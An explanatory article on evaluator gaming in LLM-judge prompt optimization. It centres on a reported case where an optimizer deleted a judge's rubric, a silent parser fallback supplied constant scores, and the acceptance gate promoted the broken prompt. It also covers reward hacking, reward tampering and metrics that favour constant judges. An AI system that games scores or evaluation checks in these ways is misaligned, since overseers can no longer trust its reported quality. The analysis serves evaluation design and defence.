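# How an optimizer can improve an LLM judge's score by degrading the judge: rubric deletion and other forms of evaluator gaming

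## How an LLM judge is built and tuned

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that a developer has instructed to grade work. Companies use LLM judges to score chatbot replies, summaries, contract reviews and computer code, because human graders are slow and expensive and an ordinary program cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense. How well a judge grades depends a good deal on the wording of its instructions, called its prompt. Engineers used to revise the prompt by hand, but many now use an optimizer, a program that proposes changes, usually with the help of a second language model, and keeps the versions that score best. An optimizer can also find changes that improve the score but damage the judge. In one case from 2026, the winning edit deleted the grading criteria altogether.

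### From a repository to a number

Wahi (2026) reports that case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. The judge rates code repositories from 1 to 5, both overall and on four aspects of quality. It is a convenient example because one can compare its numerical scores with a human reviewer's.

Grading starts with an item, here a directory of roughly ten to fifty source files. The harness, which is the code that runs the judge, places the files in the prompt next to the rubric, the written grading criteria. Rubrics vary widely in length. *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad*, from the data company Snowflake, includes a short one for a judge that checks whether a source text supports a statement. The prompt contains a role for the judge, an instruction to output only a number from 0 to 3, and a single criterion, that statements with direct support in the source should score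 high. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) gave a judge of news summaries an even shorter starting prompt, "Rate from 1 to 5". Their optimizer later expanded the instruction for one criterion, fluency, to about 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The judge answers in text, which has to be converted into scores before it can be averaged, so developers prescribe an output format. The judge prompt in *UPA* (2026), a system that searches for good prompts automatically, ends with a template that has a slot for a brief analysis and a slot for one of five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better". A parser, a small piece of code in the harness, then looks for the expected field and extracts the score.

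Parsers fail when the output format changes. In one of Wahi's other pipelines, an edit to a prompt changed the requested output from a single structured record to a list of findings. The model returned a list of correct findings, but the scoring script was written to read a single record and crashed, which in some setups meant a pass rate of 0%. When a harness can't read an answer, it can halt, ask the judge again, drop the item, or insert a fallback score in place of the missing grade, and this choice determines how the unreadable answer affects the average. Darshan and Divekar chose to ask again.

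Developers check a judge's scores by comparing them with reference labels, the scores that the judge is supposed to reproduce. These usually come from human experts. For the repository benchmark, senior engineers scored 15 repositories and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39. The judge is therefore compared with another model on 39 of the 54 repositories, a weakness that Wahi acknowledges.

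### Exact match and mean absolute error

An agreement metric condenses the comparison into one figure. Write $s_i$ for the judge's score on item $i$, $y_i$ for the reference label, and $N$ for the number of items. Two common metrics are exact match (EM) and mean absolute error (MAE):

$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{\text{number of items with } s_i = y_i}{N}$$

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{|s_1 - y_1| + |s_2 - y_2| + \dots + |s_N - y_N|}{N}$$

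Exact match (EM) is the share of items on which the judge's score equals the label. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the two in points, so lower is better. An MAE of 1 on a five-point scale means that the judge's score is off by one point on average.

The two metrics can disagree about which judge is better. Suppose two judges grade five repositories as follows (the numbers are invented):

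| Repository | Reference label | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| EM | | 40% | 0% |
| MAE | | 1.2 | 1.0 |

An optimizer that maximizes exact match (EM) would keep Judge X, which matches two labels exactly but is badly wrong on the worst repository. One that minimizes mean absolute error (MAE) would keep Judge Y, which matches no label exactly but is never off by more than a point.

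Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Spearman correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the items matches the humans' ranking, regardless of the size of the scores. Darshan and Divekar reported their results in Spearman correlation but, in half of their configurations, used MAE to choose which prompts to keep. When the selection metric differs from the reported metric, a gain in one may not produce a gain in the other.

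### One round of prompt optimization

Judge calibration means rewriting a judge's prompt to improve its agreement metric. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, a system for tuning prompts at LinkedIn, write the general problem in a form that makes every part of the pipeline visible:

$$P^* = \arg\max_{P}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g\big(\pi(f(P, x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model that answers prompt $P$ on item $x_i$, $\pi$ is the parser, and $g$ compares the parsed score with the label $y_i$. For MAE, $g$ can be the negative absolute difference. The rubric appears in this expression only as part of the string $P$. If the average rises, the edit counts as an improvement, regardless of what happened to the grading criteria or whether the rise came from $f$ or $\pi$.

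Lu and colleagues found that much of their system's lead on a set of public reasoning tasks came from prompts that corrected the output format, because the parser could not read the answers to the original prompt. On the four tasks without a format mismatch, the lead over GEPA, a rival optimizer, shrank to about three percentage points. The format corrections were legitimate, but a higher score alone doesn't show whether the format or the reasoning improved.

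In each round of the search, the harness runs the judge on a batch of labelled repositories and lists where its scores disagree with the labels. In Wahi's data, for example, the judge gave 4 for robustness to a service that allocated memory in a loop and never released it, while the human expert gave it 1. The optimizer reads the current prompt and a handful of these errors, then proposes an edit, such as a rule that caps the score of any service with this kind of leak. The harness reruns the judge with the edited prompt and recomputes the metric. A rule called the acceptance gate then determines whether to keep the new prompt or restore the old one.

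*Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, by Chu, Li and colleagues, illustrates the middle steps. Their judge scored teachers' comments on pupils' mathematics from 0 to 2. In a batch of 64 comments it made 42 errors, all of them too generous, and 25 of these gave a 1 to a comment that deserved a 0. A second model received the errors, some correctly graded comments for contrast, and a full table of which scores the judge had confused with which. It diagnosed that the judge took phrases like "some understanding" as evidence of analysis, and it proposed a rule that vague acknowledgement without detailed analysis scores 0. The system then tested several prompts with rules like this and kept the most promising for the next round.

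Acceptance gates differ in strictness. One setting that Darshan and Divekar tested accepts a prompt if its MAE on separate validation items is no worse than before. Lu and colleagues' system returns to the best earlier prompt whenever the main metric falls below its highest value so far. Both compare a single aggregate number. In *RubricWorld*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such a number can hide damage. For example, an edit that fixes 6 of 20 wrong decisions and spoils 2 of 80 correct ones appears only as a net gain of four. Their gate measures corrections and new errors separately, but it needs fresh labelled answers each round.

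Running the judge uses far more tokens than any other part of tuning it. Wahi recorded the full token use of one optimization run on a contract suite of a hundred cases. Diagnosing errors, drafting the edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the evaluation took about 45 million. The ratio is only a rough guide because it comes from one run, but it explains why optimizers test most candidates on small samples.

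### TextGrad, GEPA and their relatives

Optimizers differ mainly in what they show the model that writes the edits and in how many candidate prompts they keep. The simplest ones use only scores. *Object Aligner* (2026) describes two early examples: APE, which generates many instructions and keeps the one that scores highest, and OPRO, which generates new prompts from earlier prompts and their scores.

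Textual-gradient methods add written criticism. In *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), one model call criticizes an output, another turns the criticism into advice on how to change the prompt, and a third uses the advice to rewrite the prompt. The name comes from neural network training, where a gradient is a list of numbers that shows which direction to adjust the network. *TextGrad* calls this a metaphor, and Darshan and Divekar cite later work that finds it a poor explanation of why the methods succeed. In the original experiments, the process ran for 12 rounds of three examples each, and a new prompt replaced the old one only if it did better on validation data.

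Evolutionary methods keep a population of prompts, alter or combine them, and use the higher-scoring ones to produce the next generation. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds reflection, in which a language model reads a record of what happened and writes down what went wrong. The system picks a prompt from its pool, runs it on a small batch, and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback from the evaluator. A reflection model then proposes a revision. If the revision beats its parent on the same batch, it joins the pool and is scored on a larger validation set. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those with the top score on at least one validation case, rather than always taking the one with the best average. This keeps prompts that do well only on certain cases and makes the search less likely to stall.

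These methods give uneven results when applied to judges. Darshan and Divekar ran a TextGrad-style loop in ten configurations on a small open model, and in six of them no optimized prompt beat the prompt "Rate from 1 to 5". The best configuration, which tuned a separate prompt for each criterion, raised the Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.274 to 0.305. With stronger models, the same configuration raised it from 0.287 to 0.403. Snowflake also found that TextGrad failed with its default setup. It worked once the engineers restricted it to data where the judge was too lenient and wrote a loss function that penalized leniency. The optimizer added two sentences to the rubric, one of which begins "Be cautious of false positives". On 11,000 separate examples, the share of passed statements that were actually supported rose from 62% to 78%, while the share of supported statements that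 the judge passed fell from 88% to 85%.

Judges are now tuned for products as well as benchmarks. The LinkedIn team applied its optimizer to 13 judging tasks from deployed systems and compared it most closely with other optimizers on three of them. On the hardest of the three, a check on job locations in a hiring assistant, its optimizer reached an average kappa of 0.48 over seven runs, against 0.26 for GEPA and 0.16 for TextGrad, though TextGrad used an older model as its critic. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) treat calibration as routine maintenance, to be repeated as new feedback arrives. Their judge scores e-commerce conversations from 1 to 5, and they evaluate it by mean absolute error (MAE). In one of their methods, rubric synthesis, a strong model writes six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one. The harness then tests these twelve and the unchanged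 prompt on the same small sample and keeps the best. The researchers compared 23 configurations on two judge models and found no optimizer that was best for both.

### Two loops

The same optimizers serve two purposes, which can go wrong in different ways. In judge calibration, the optimizer edits the judge's prompt and keeps the version that agrees best with a fixed set of labels. In task optimization, the optimizer edits another system, such as a coding assistant, and uses a fixed judge's verdicts on that system's output to choose which edits to keep.

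| | Judge calibration | Task optimization |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The judge's prompt | The prompt or model that does the task |
| What stays fixed | Reference labels, metric, harness | The judge |
| What the optimizer maximizes | Agreement with the labels | The judge's verdict |
| What the designers want | Sound grades on new items | Better work |

Developers often tune a judge first and then use it for grading. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), the developers tuned a judge on 20 human-labelled samples by inserting labelled examples into its prompt. Its alignment with the human scores, a measure based on absolute differences, rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on ten held-out samples. They then used the judge to score all their remaining test questions. Ten samples are few, and any flaw that calibration leaves in a judge, or introduces,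 carries over into its later grading.

### Proxy score, true quality and reward hacking

In both loops, the optimizer tries to improve a proxy score, which stands in for the true quality that the designers wanted but that is harder to measure. For the repository judge, the proxy score is EM or MAE on the labelled repositories, and the true quality is whether a competent engineer would accept its grades on code that nobody has labelled.

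Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its value as a measure once people make it a target. For example, a call centre might judge its staff by the average length of their calls. Short calls are a reasonable sign of competence as long as nobody is trying to keep them short. Once bonuses depend on the average, employees can lower it by solving problems faster or, more easily, by hanging up on customers with difficult problems.

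Reward hacking occurs when an optimizer raises the proxy score by exploiting an error in it, without making the intended improvement. This doesn't require an intention to cheat, since a program that made random edits and kept the highest-scoring ones could do it. Some disappointing runs are failed searches rather than reward hacking, as when Darshan and Divekar's prompts scored no higher than the starting prompt.

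Evaluator gaming is reward hacking that exploits an error in the evaluator, meaning the judge, its metric, its labels or its harness. In task optimization, the error is typically a bias in the judge's scoring, which a model can exploit by learning to use phrases that raise its score without doing better work. Judge calibration revises the judge itself, so the exploitable errors are in the components around it, including the labels, the agreement formula and the default that the parser inserts when it cannot parse an answer.

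## The case in which deleting the rubric raised the score

The deletion happened in an early prototype of the loop that calibrated the repository judge. Wahi described it in September 2026 in two short passages that give the order of events and the judge's error before and after.

### How the emptied prompt won

The judge was poor to begin with, giving 4s and 5s where the reference labels averaged closer to 3, and its mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.96. One of the optimizer's proposals replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, the words "Core Rubrics" between two sets of dots. Wahi gives no cause for the deletion, but it may have been a copying slip, since language models often use such placeholders for unchanged sections when they copy out a long document.

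The harness then ran the judge with the new prompt. Without a rubric, the judge answered in ordinary prose with none of the expected rating fields, so the parser failed. Whenever parsing failed, the harness entered a fallback score of 3 on every dimension and continued without a warning. A rule like this keeps one malformed answer from halting an expensive run, but here it supplied all the scores.

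The harness computed the MAE as usual and got 0.92, because a flat 3 was closer to the labels on average than the original judge's high scores. The acceptance gate compared 0.92 with 0.96 and promoted the emptied prompt. If the team had deployed that prompt with the same harness, every repository would have received a 3, regardless of its code.

Wahi stresses that every component behaved as specified. The optimizer proposed an edit, the harness kept running when it received bad output, the metric measured a distance, and the gate kept the smaller distance. But they all relied on the mistaken assumption that the numbers reaching the metric were grades the judge had given.

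A little arithmetic shows how the fallback could take over. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the parser cannot read. Then

$$\mathrm{MAE} = (1-p)\,\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{read}} + p\,\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{fallback}}$$

where the first error covers the answers that the parser could read and the second covers the items that received a 3. In normal use $p$ is small. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in seven LLM judges, reports that the parser failed on fewer than 3% of answers for each of them. On a five-point scale, entering a 3 in place of the judge's real score changes the error on that item by at most two points. At a failure rate of 3%, the fallback can therefore move the MAE by no more than 0.06. When $p$ reaches 1, the first term vanishes and the result depends only on the labels and the number 3.

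The value of $p$ depends partly on the prompt, which the optimizer edits. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) tested LLM judges on code comments in several languages. One large model gave readable answers in most settings but often failed to when prompted in Greek to reason step by step. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of a dental hygiene coach, found that missing scores clustered in particular judges and metrics and, for one model, in longer prompts. Repeating the request did not help, because the local models ran with randomness switched off and produced the same unreadable answers again. If a harness replaces unreadable answers with a fallback number, that number becomes part of the metric, and an edit to the prompt can trigger it.

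### How far to trust the account

Wahi, the sole author, cannot release the internal infrastructure the systems run on, so outsiders cannot rerun the incident. All the models came from one proprietary family, and the results come from single runs. These limits rule out any estimate of how often optimizers delete rubrics, but they matter less for the claim that it can happen, because the mechanism requires just a silent fallback near the middle of the labels and a gate that checks only the average error.

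The improvement was also small. If the two figures cover the overall score on all 54 repositories, a drop of 0.04 is a total of about two points across the benchmark. Wahi did not measure how much the judge's MAE varies between runs, so the original prompt might have beaten the emptied one in another run. But most legitimate edits gained no more. In a later campaign of six rounds, Wahi's team made four successive changes to the content of the judge's instructions. Only one of them lowered the MAE from the round before, also by 0.04. On the score alone, the gate could not distinguish the deletion from the most successful of those four edits. Only the last round, which made the judge give its reasons before its score, gained more, lowering the MAE by 0.15.

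That later campaign began with an MAE of 0.67 on the 54 repositories, far below the 0.96 in the incident. The two figures must describe different prompts or different sets of repositories, and Wahi does not explain the gap. If answering 3 every time also gives an MAE of about 0.92 on the full benchmark, the emptied prompt would have done much worse than the later baseline. The case is therefore no evidence that deleting the rubric would improve the score of a good judge, since the judge it improved was weak.

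Human experts provided the reference labels for only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model labelled the rest, so the "human average" that a flat 3 happened to approach may be largely a model's average. This weakens the suggestion that a constant 3 came closer to human opinion than the original judge did. It does not change why the gate accepted the edit, since the gate would have treated any labels the same way.

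Wahi also gives two conflicting accounts of how the incident ended. In the catalogue of failures, the gate promoted the emptied prompt and only a human audit caught it. A later table counts 13 times in roughly fifty iterations that automatic checks rejected or reversed an edit. One of the 13, listed as the same incident, is the replacement of a rubric with a placeholder. Wahi describes all 13 as bad promotions that did not happen, but this one did. Perhaps the team later ran the old edit through its new checks, or perhaps the optimizer produced a second placeholder, but Wahi mentions neither. The conflict casts little doubt on the deletion itself, but it makes the table poor evidence that an automatic check has ever stopped such an edit in live use.

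### Silent fallbacks in other pipelines

Wahi's appears to be the only published report of an optimizer raising an LLM judge's score by emptying the rubric, though examples of silent fallbacks are easy to find.

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 evaluation harnesses and classified 16,560 issues filed by their users and developers. When a scoring algorithm was wrong, the harness tended to print a plausible number and raise no exception. One widely used harness gave a model nearly perfect marks on every summarization task in a test suite, and a user discovered the fault only by comparing the marks with published results. In another tool, a model component ignored a valid setting and used a default, again without raising an error. Only 8.8% of the harnesses could alert users when scores got worse between runs.

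*BUG FIX* (x86girl, 2026), a proposed change to a software project on GitHub, describes an LLM-judge metric that turned failed evaluations into scores of 0.0 without a warning. The causes ranged from network failures to malformed answers from the judge, and the zeros looked like genuine low marks. *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026) describes a similar problem in a tool that helps academics promote their research. A daily scan scored a couple of dozen items and found none relevant. This looked like a quiet week, but it was a failure that the system had not logged.

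The share of affected items can be large. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own procedure for testing benchmarks in *Auditing the Audit* and found that, on one combination of model and benchmark, the program could extract an answer from only 44% of responses. It marked the other 56% as incorrect by default. Rewording a question could change the style of the response and therefore the chance that the program could extract an answer, so a measured change in accuracy might reflect the extraction code and not the model. No optimizer was selecting prompts by these scores, in this case or the earlier ones, so the faults made the scores misleading but didn't cause any prompt to be selected.

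Other developers choose a deliberately harsh fallback. *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about compilers, gives zero for the judge-scored parts of an answer when the harness cannot read the judge's output. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), a method for training models to use software tools, does the same so that malformed judgments cannot feed false rewards into training. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, tries several answer formats in turn. If it still cannot find a score, it excludes that judgment and counts it in a published failure rate.

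Either policy would have changed the outcome in Wahi's loop. The lowest possible label was 1, so a fallback of 0 would have given the emptied prompt an MAE of at least 1.0, and the gate would have rejected it. Excluding unreadable answers would have left no scores to average.

The optimizer's freedom to edit the rubric mattered as much as the fallback. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, also tuned its judge by keeping the prompt with the lowest MAE on each criterion. But it fixed the general instructions, criteria definitions, scales and output format, and let the search change only additional guidance, so the optimizer could not delete the grading criteria. It also reported numeric coverage, or how often the judge gave a usable number.

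### An ordinary bug or reward hacking?

A sceptical engineer could call this bad error handling. The harness recorded a failure to grade as an average grade, a programmer could fix that in a few lines, and none of it required a clever optimizer. Wahi's classification partly supports this objection, because it lists the incident under harness and metric failures and keeps reward hacking as a separate class. Li and colleagues also treat answer-extraction failures as software defects that a competent engineering review should catch without knowing the benchmark's purpose.

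Wahi nevertheless argues that nothing in the sequence was "a bug in the ordinary sense", because each part met its specification. This defence is weak, because a specification can itself be wrong. A rule that records a respectable grade for unreadable output is bad even when the code follows it.

The effect of selection on the bug is clearer when compared with a fault from an evaluation that had no optimizer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes such a fault in an appendix. An LLM judge graded a small model's answers with verdicts that included CORRECT and INCORRECT. The parser searched for the word CORRECT first, and since INCORRECT contains it, every INCORRECT verdict counted as CORRECT. The small model therefore appeared to have answered every trivia question correctly. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had already read transcripts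 with wrong answers. They fixed the parser and regraded the saved transcripts, which corrected the number and undid the damage.

In Wahi's loop, a fault of the same kind decided which prompt survived. The fallback had little influence while the judge's answers were readable, but once a candidate made them all unreadable, the gate favored that candidate because of the failure. The emptied prompt would have lost without the fallback. If the loop had not been selecting prompts, the fallback would only have produced one odd evaluation result, which somebody might have missed. Because the outcome required both the fallback and the selection, the incident was a software bug and also a case of reward hacking, whether or not the optimizer had information about the fallback.

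In this incident, one proposal triggered the fallback, possibly by accident, and the gate kept it. That doesn't establish Wahi's stronger claim that the search process "sought out" errors in the evaluation.

How often a search encounters a flaw still matters, but the number of encounters needed to exploit it depends on the method. A gate that keeps the highest-scoring candidate can promote a broken prompt after a single encounter. Reinforcement learning trains a model by making rewarded answers more likely, so the model may never learn to exploit a flaw that comes up too rarely. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines this kind of training with an LLM judge providing the rewards. The researchers wanted to train only against judges whose flaws would come up often enough to be learned. They looked for a judge that accepted a certain kind of worthless answer about 10% of the time. If the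 model produced such answers about 4% of the time, it would collect roughly one undeserved reward per training step, or about 300 over the run. They skipped one judge because the expected rate was below 0.17 per step.

How engineers label the incident affects what they do next. Repairing the parser is enough if the incident was only a bug, but if selection was part of the cause, the repaired loop will still promote the next candidate that benefits from an undiscovered flaw.

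### Gaming a metric and tampering with it

The word "hacking" can suggest that the optimizer broke into the scoring system and changed it. In reinforcement learning research, that is called reward tampering, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. The paper uses "reward hacking" more broadly, for obtaining unintended reward for any reason, and does not count gaming a reward function as tampering. Tampering is like a student altering the marks in the examiner's book, rather than learning to write what a careless examiner likes.

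Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world to illustrate tampering. An agent is supposed to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Special tiles set how many points each type of object earns, and the agent can change these values by stepping on the tiles. An agent that simply maximizes its reward will set both values to plus one and then collect both rocks and diamonds. The researchers point out that this counts as tampering only because the designers regard those tiles as the reward function and assumed that the agent would leave them alone. The grid's rules do not distinguish these tiles from any others.

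Emptying the prompt can be read as gaming rather than tampering, because the optimizer edited only the text it had permission to edit. The deletion looks like tampering because an LLM judge normally produces the reward. In judge calibration, however, the judge is what the optimizer is revising, and the reward is the judge's agreement with the labels. The labels, the MAE formula, the parser and the fallback rule together produce that reward, and the optimizer changed none of them. Tampering would have meant, for example, altering the labels or changing the fallback from 3 to whatever number gave the lowest error.

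One can also count only the MAE formula as the reward function. Everitt and colleagues recognize a second form of tampering, in which an agent corrupts the information the reward function receives. The case resembles this form because the emptied prompt caused the formula to receive invented scores in place of the judge's grades. But the harness produced those scores under a rule its engineers had written, and anyone reading the code could have predicted them. "Gaming" therefore seems the better word, though the argument for it depends on treating the fallback as part of the evaluator.

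Engineers can prevent much tampering by denying the optimizer write access to the labels and the harness, but this would not have helped here because the optimizer did not need that access.

The classification changes if a promoted judge goes on to grade other systems, because its prompt then becomes part of their reward function. The same rubric deletion would count as tampering if one optimizer could edit both the judge and, say, a coding assistant, and kept changes to the judge because they raised the assistant's scores.

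## Why a judge that always gives the same score can win

The fallback score had turned the emptied prompt into a constant judge, one that gives every item the same score. A constant judge can't tell good work from bad, but it can have a lower mean absolute error (MAE) than a judge that ranks the same work quite well. An optimizer could get the same scores without a parser fault by writing "Always answer 3" in the prompt.

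### When a constant has the lower error

The median label is the constant score with the lowest MAE. Suppose a judge gives every item the score $c$. Raising $c$ by a small amount increases the error by that amount on every item whose label is at or below $c$, and reduces it by the same amount on every item whose label is above $c$. Raising $c$ therefore lowers the MAE as long as more than half of the labels are above it. Similarly, lowering $c$ helps as long as more than half are below it. At the median, neither condition holds, so neither change lowers the MAE.

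An MAE means little unless one compares it with the MAE a judge would get by giving every item the median expert score, without reading the items. When experts give most items similar scores, that baseline MAE is small and hard to beat.

Mean squared error (MSE), which squares each difference before averaging, shows more clearly which judges lose to a constant. Write $s$ for the judge's scores, $y$ for the labels, $\bar y$ for the average label, and $b$ for the judge's bias, the average of $s - y$. The average of a set of squared numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance, a measure of how widely they spread. Applied to the two judges, this gives

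$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{judge}} = b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s-y)$$

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{constant}} = \mathrm{Var}(y) + (\bar y - c)^2$$

so the constant wins when

$$b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s-y) > \mathrm{Var}(y) + (\bar y - c)^2$$

The left side grows if the judge is consistently too generous or too harsh, or if its errors vary a lot from item to item. The right side is small if the labels lie close together and the constant is near their average.

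Even an unbiased judge can have a larger squared error than a constant score. If the judge's scores have the same average and variance as the labels, and their correlation with the labels is $r$, its mean squared error is $\mathrm{Var}(s-y) = 2(1-r)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$. This exceeds $\mathrm{Var}(y)$, the error from always giving the average label, whenever $r$ is below 0.5. Correlations that low are common. Darshan and Divekar's best judge of news summaries, for example, reached only 0.403. That figure is a rank correlation, and the spread of the judge's scores may differ from that of the labels, so a constant might not have won there, but the figure does show that a judge needn't be absurdly bad to be at risk. An optimizer can often lower a weak judge's error without making its scores constant, by getting it to give 2s and 4s where it used to give 1s and 5s.

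### A worked example

The following scores for 25 repositories are invented, but they give the same error values as Wahi's incident, 0.96 for the judge and 0.92 for a constant score of 3.

| Human score | Judge's score | Number of repositories | Judge's error on each | Error of a constant 3 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
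| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The judge's errors add up to 24 points and the constant's to 23, which gives MAEs of 0.96 and 0.92. The median human score is 3, so no other constant would have a lower MAE.

This judge tracks the human scores fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.78, but all of its errors are too generous. Subtracting one point from every score lowers its MAE to 0.52. Bias also accounts for most of the judge's MSE, contributing 0.92 of the 1.44 total and leaving 0.52 from everything else. The constant's MSE is 1.24, so the judge would have beaten it on MSE with a bias below about 0.85 points, if the rest of its error had stayed the same.

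Wahi describes the original judge's scores as noisy, but the two published errors fit a lenient judge that ranks well equally well, and MAE alone can't distinguish the two. The gate discarded little of value if the judge was noisy, but if it was only lenient, the gate discarded a good ranking that a one-line correction could have made useful.

### The same scores under other metrics

Other agreement metrics lead to different conclusions about the same 25 repositories. Besides exact match (EM) and Cohen's kappa, the table includes Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct scores calculated for each of the five labels, then averaged.

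| Metric | Judge | Constant 3 | Judge minus one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (lower is better) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| EM | 28% | 24% | 48% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.78 | undefined | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.07 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.45 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 35% | 20% | 35% |

Under exact match, the judge beats a constant 3 but loses to a constant 2. The best constant under this metric is the most common label, which here is 2, and a judge that always answered 2 would score 32%. Exact match guards against a judge that stays near the right score without ever reaching it, but it penalizes a miss of one point as much as a miss of four.

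Correlation requires the scores to vary. If a judge always gives the same score, the formula divides by zero, and most programming languages return "not a number" (NaN), for which every greater-than or less-than comparison is false. A gate that accepts a prompt only if its correlation is higher than before will therefore reject the constant judge, but a gate that rejects a prompt only if its correlation is lower will accept it. Correlation also ignores leniency, so the lenient judge and its corrected version both get 0.78, even though a team that ships any repository scoring 4 or more would get very different results from the two.

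*Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of LLM judges with human graders, addresses this by testing correlation first and kappa second. A judge passes the second test if its average kappa with the humans is within one standard deviation of the humans' average kappa with each other, which was 0.801. The judge in the example would fail this test badly despite a respectable correlation.

The formula for kappa uses the observed agreement $P_o$ and the chance agreement $P_e$, which depends on how often each grader uses each score:

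$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A judge that always gives 3 agrees with the 24% of labels that are 3. Its expected agreement by chance is also 24%, so its kappa is 0, as it is for any other constant score. The lenient judge is valuable for its ranking, but its kappa is only 0.07 because ordinary kappa treats a near miss the same as a large error.

Quadratic weighting restores that credit, which suits ordered scales. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used it for a judge that scored the structure of proposed laws on five levels. The judge matched the experts' combined score exactly on 66.7% of 135 examples and was within one level on 98.5%, and its weighted kappa was 0.84. Kappa between pairs of human experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, so the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. However, an optimizer can raise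 quadratic-weighted kappa a good deal by fixing a few large errors and leaving the small ones alone. Judge Y in the earlier table of five repositories matched none of the labels, yet its quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.39.

### When one label dominates

When most labels are the same, a judge that always gives that label gets high raw agreement. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared 7,763 failures by OpenAI and Anthropic models at recommending products, sorted by the stage at which each failure occurred. The two companies' models agreed on the stage in 95.1% of cases. But about 96% of failures on each side fell in the first stage, so 93.0% agreement was expected by chance, and kappa was only 0.29. A judge that always answered "first stage" would have agreed with the OpenAI results 96.8% of the time.

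Kappa removes this advantage, but on strongly skewed labels it can be very low even when graders nearly always agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court decisions, the ratings of one quality matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Almost all the ratings fell in one category, so the agreement expected by chance was about as high as the observed agreement. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports the same effect for LLM judges that look for rule violations by coding agents. One judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on improper file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare violations. A judge that always answers "no violation" has a kappa of 0, so a gate that maximized kappa would select it over the real judge on both rare violations.

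Researchers who run into this paradox often switch to a different coefficient. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK (a version of kappa adjusted for skew) instead of kappa for its deliberately skewed validation sets. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a paper on recommending legal documents, argues for AC2, the weighted form of AC1. These coefficients stay high when two graders agree on nearly everything, which is reasonable for checking whether human annotators understood their instructions.

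PABAK and AC1 are dangerous targets for an optimizer. If humans pass 95 of 100 answers and a judge passes all 100, the judge's kappa is 0, but its PABAK is 0.90 and its AC1 is about 0.95. Both measures avoid penalizing honest graders for skewed data, but for the same reason they give a high score to a judge that does no grading. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports a related warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance and so measures something else.

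Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, start from what a pass/fail judge is for. Developers often use one to compare how frequently different models misbehave. Let $x$ be the true share of violations in a model's answers, TPR the share of real violations that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The judge will report a violation rate of

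$$\text{reported rate} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot x + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-x)$$

If two models' true violation rates differ by $\Delta x$, their reported rates differ by $(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\Delta x$. The factor in brackets is Youden's $J$, and balanced accuracy is the same quantity rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A constant judge flags everything or nothing, so its TPR and FPR are equal and $J$ is 0. It therefore reports the same violation rate for every model, whatever the true differences.

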